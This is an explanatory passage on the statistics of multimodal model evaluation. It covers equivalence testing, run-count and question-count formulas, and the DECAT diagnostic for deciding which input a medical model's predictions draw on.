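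Lin concludes that most of the lead came from switching models, not from the audio. The model did worse with the wrong soundtrack, which suggests that it used sound to some extent. Without a version of the same model trained on silent video, nobody can tell how much sound could have added, or whether the model adapts to silence.

### Training runs or test questions?

The right statistics depend on whether the claim is about one trained model or a training method. To show that a particular model ignores the camera, the tester compares its answers to the same questions with the correct and the swapped image. A claim that training with modality dropout makes models ignore the camera requires a set of separate training runs, each counted as one observation, because another run of the same method could turn out differently. Comparisons with a retrained reference usually test claims about the method.

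More test questions can't make up for too few runs. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) simulated comparisons of two training methods and calculated 95% confidence intervals from the test questions alone. When runs varied a lot, these intervals contained the true difference only about 53% of the time.

### Showing that two scores are equal

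The conclusions about Q and R depend on scores being equal, and "no significant difference" doesn't show that. A small experiment may find no significant difference because it is too imprecise to detect one. With a very large experiment, even a difference far too small to matter can be significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, is large enough for this, with more than 11,000 paired trials.

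An equivalence test avoids both problems. Before the experiment, the tester chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would change a practical decision, such as the gain that would justify paying for a sensor. The tester then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and declares the scores equivalent only if the whole interval lies between minus and plus the margin. This gives the same result as two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each limit.

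Knopov and Shvai test for equivalence in an earlier study by Knopov, which compared two ways of training an image model. The average AUROCs differed by 0.0056, within the equivalence margin of 0.01. But the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043, so the data were compatible with equivalence and with a meaningful difference in either direction. With only two runs per method, the study had roughly a 3% chance of demonstrating equivalence.

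### How many runs and questions are enough?

Suppose the tester wants an 80% chance of showing that R and its reference are equivalent when they truly are equal. Knopov and Shvai's formula for the number of runs is

runs per method ≥ 2 × s² × (1.645 + 1.282)² / margin² ≈ 17.1 × (s / margin)²

where s is the standard deviation of the score between runs. If s is 0.8 points and the margin is 1 point, the formula gives 11 runs. A correction for small samples raises this to 12 runs of R's training method and 12 of the reference's. Halving the margin to 0.5 points raises the number to 45. For a margin of 2 points the corrected formula gives 4, but Knopov and Shvai advise using at least five because the formula is unreliable below that.

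These figures assume the true difference is zero. If R's method were really 0.56 points better than the reference's, showing equivalence within 1 point would take about 42 runs of each method.

The tester also has to estimate s, usually from a pilot of four to six runs per method, which often gives too low a value. When Knopov and Shvai tried the procedure on 1,000 small image classifiers, experiments planned from the pilot's estimate succeeded only 60% to 66% of the time instead of 80%. Planning from the upper end of an 80% confidence bound on the variance raised this to between 78% and 80%, but required about 50% more runs.

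Even five runs can miss an input's benefit if only some runs learn to use it. If each run has a one-in-five chance of learning to use the input, all five will fail about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and the tester may wrongly conclude that the input is useless. Knopov and Shvai warn that testers can miss rare failed runs in the same way.

For a claim about one model, the relevant quantity is the share of questions that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. With the same 5% error rate and 80% chance of success, and again assuming no true difference, the number of independent questions needed is approximately

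questions ≥ 8.56 × share that change / margin²

In the earlier example with 100 questions about images, the swap changed 24% of them in this way. At that rate, showing that accuracy stays within 2 percentage points would take about 5,100 questions, compared with about 860 if only 4% changed.

When the number of questions is fixed, the tester can report the tightest margin the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does. This margin is the size of the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors. For those 100 questions, the observed difference is 0 and the standard error is 4.9 points, so the margin is about 8 points. The unchanged score of 70% would therefore be weak evidence that the images made no difference to accuracy.

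*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the smallest effect such a test could detect before deciding whether to run it. In Lin's audit, the smallest effect that 200 questions about long videos could reliably detect was between 8.3 and 10.4 points, larger than the gains of 1 to 5 points that papers in the field typically report. Of the random 200-question subsets, 35.8% reversed the direction of the effect found on all 900 questions. With all 900, Lin could show that several methods of choosing video frames were equivalent to evenly spaced frames, but only within 5 points.

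### Testing a diagnostic where the truth is known

A tester can try a diagnostic on simulated data, where the right answer is known. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) checks its measure on rules such as Y = X1 + X2, Y = X1 + 10 × X2 and Y = X2. As expected, the two inputs contributed about equally under the first rule, and the input with the larger weight dominated under the second. But the inputs were always independent, so the check doesn't test how the measure handles redundant inputs.

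Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?*, ran a much larger check on DECAT, their diagnostic for medical models. DECAT examines embeddings, the lists of numbers that an encoder produces from each input, such as a tissue slide or a measurement of gene activity. For a given prediction task, it assigns each input to one of four scenarios or returns "indeterminate". It relies on five metrics, most of which it compares with the values that arise by chance when patients or labels are shuffled:

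| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Whether a patient's two embeddings are more alike than those of different patients |
| Prototype consistency | Whether a patient's two embeddings are equally close to a common reference point |
| Localisation | Whether the part of the embedding shared between inputs predicts better than the part specific to one input |
| Transfer | Whether predictors trained on two groups of patients rank a third group in the same order |
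| Stability | Whether predictive scores shift between two outside groups of patients |

The verdict does not depend on prototype consistency. Localisation applies only to models that split each embedding into a shared part and an input-specific part.

Steiner and colleagues simulated 365 data sets and trained seven models on each, producing 2,555 sets of embeddings. The next table shows how often DECAT gave the correct verdict with 1,000 patients in each test group, averaged over weak and strong signals. A case is spurious when a disturbance, such as a difference between hospitals, directly affects the outcome.

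| Scenario | Where the predictive signal comes from | Correct, single embedding | Correct, split embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Something both inputs measure | 96% | 60% |
| Spurious | A disturbance such as a difference between hospitals | 46% | 44% |
| No signal | Nowhere | 96% | 95% |
| Input-specific | Something only this input measures | 0% | 31% |

Split embeddings often gave fewer correct verdicts than single embeddings, but they more often returned "indeterminate" instead of a wrong verdict. With single embeddings, DECAT wrongly reported a shared signal in 16% of the cases where there was none, compared with 0% for split embeddings. For spurious signals, split embeddings returned "indeterminate" 46% of the time. In cases that Steiner and colleagues designed to be unclassifiable, split embeddings correctly returned "indeterminate" 90% to 95% of the time, while single embeddings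 gave a confident wrong verdict over 90% of the time. A diagnostic that always returned "indeterminate" would never give a wrong verdict, so both the error rate and the share of correct verdicts matter.

For one type of single embedding, false reports of a shared signal rose from almost none with 50 patients to 22% with 1,000. The extra patients made it easier to detect a signal but no easier to tell where it came from. The localisation metric identifies the source. Without it, false reports for split embeddings rose from 0% to 25%.

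Steiner and colleagues then applied DECAT to slides and gene-activity data from 8,979 patients with 32 types of cancer. One model seemed to predict from slides whether a tumour had many mutations, but its AUROC fell by 0.24 when the researchers compared patients only within each cancer type. Much of its apparent performance came from differences between cancer types. DECAT flagged this prediction as unstable without knowing the cancer types, and did so more often as the researchers added more patients with extreme mutation counts to one test group. Comparison with a retrained reference would have missed the problem, because this test would count any gain in accuracy as a benefit, even one that may vanish at another hospital.

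The error rates on the cancer data are harder to interpret. Single embeddings led to false reports of a shared signal in 83% to 84% of the relevant cases. But many of those cases used a kind of label that the paper elsewhere treats as truly shared, and Steiner and colleagues acknowledge that the patient groups were too similar to expose the confounding. The most strongly split embeddings reduced false reports to 12%, but models of that type returned "indeterminate" 51% to 69% of the time.

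DECAT mainly helps determine whether an input is informative. Even for that question, a "shared" result doesn't mean the input is redundant, since two noisy measurements of the same thing can be better than one. A "no signal" result could mean that the data contain none or that the encoder discarded it. DECAT also can't show whether a model that combines the inputs ignores one of them, because a signal can be present in an embedding without affecting the final answer.

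It doesn't test for adaptation, because it never removes an input from a combined model to see whether the model then uses the rest differently. Such a test would withhold the gene-activity data from a model that normally receives both inputs and measure whether the slide then has a different effect on its predictions.
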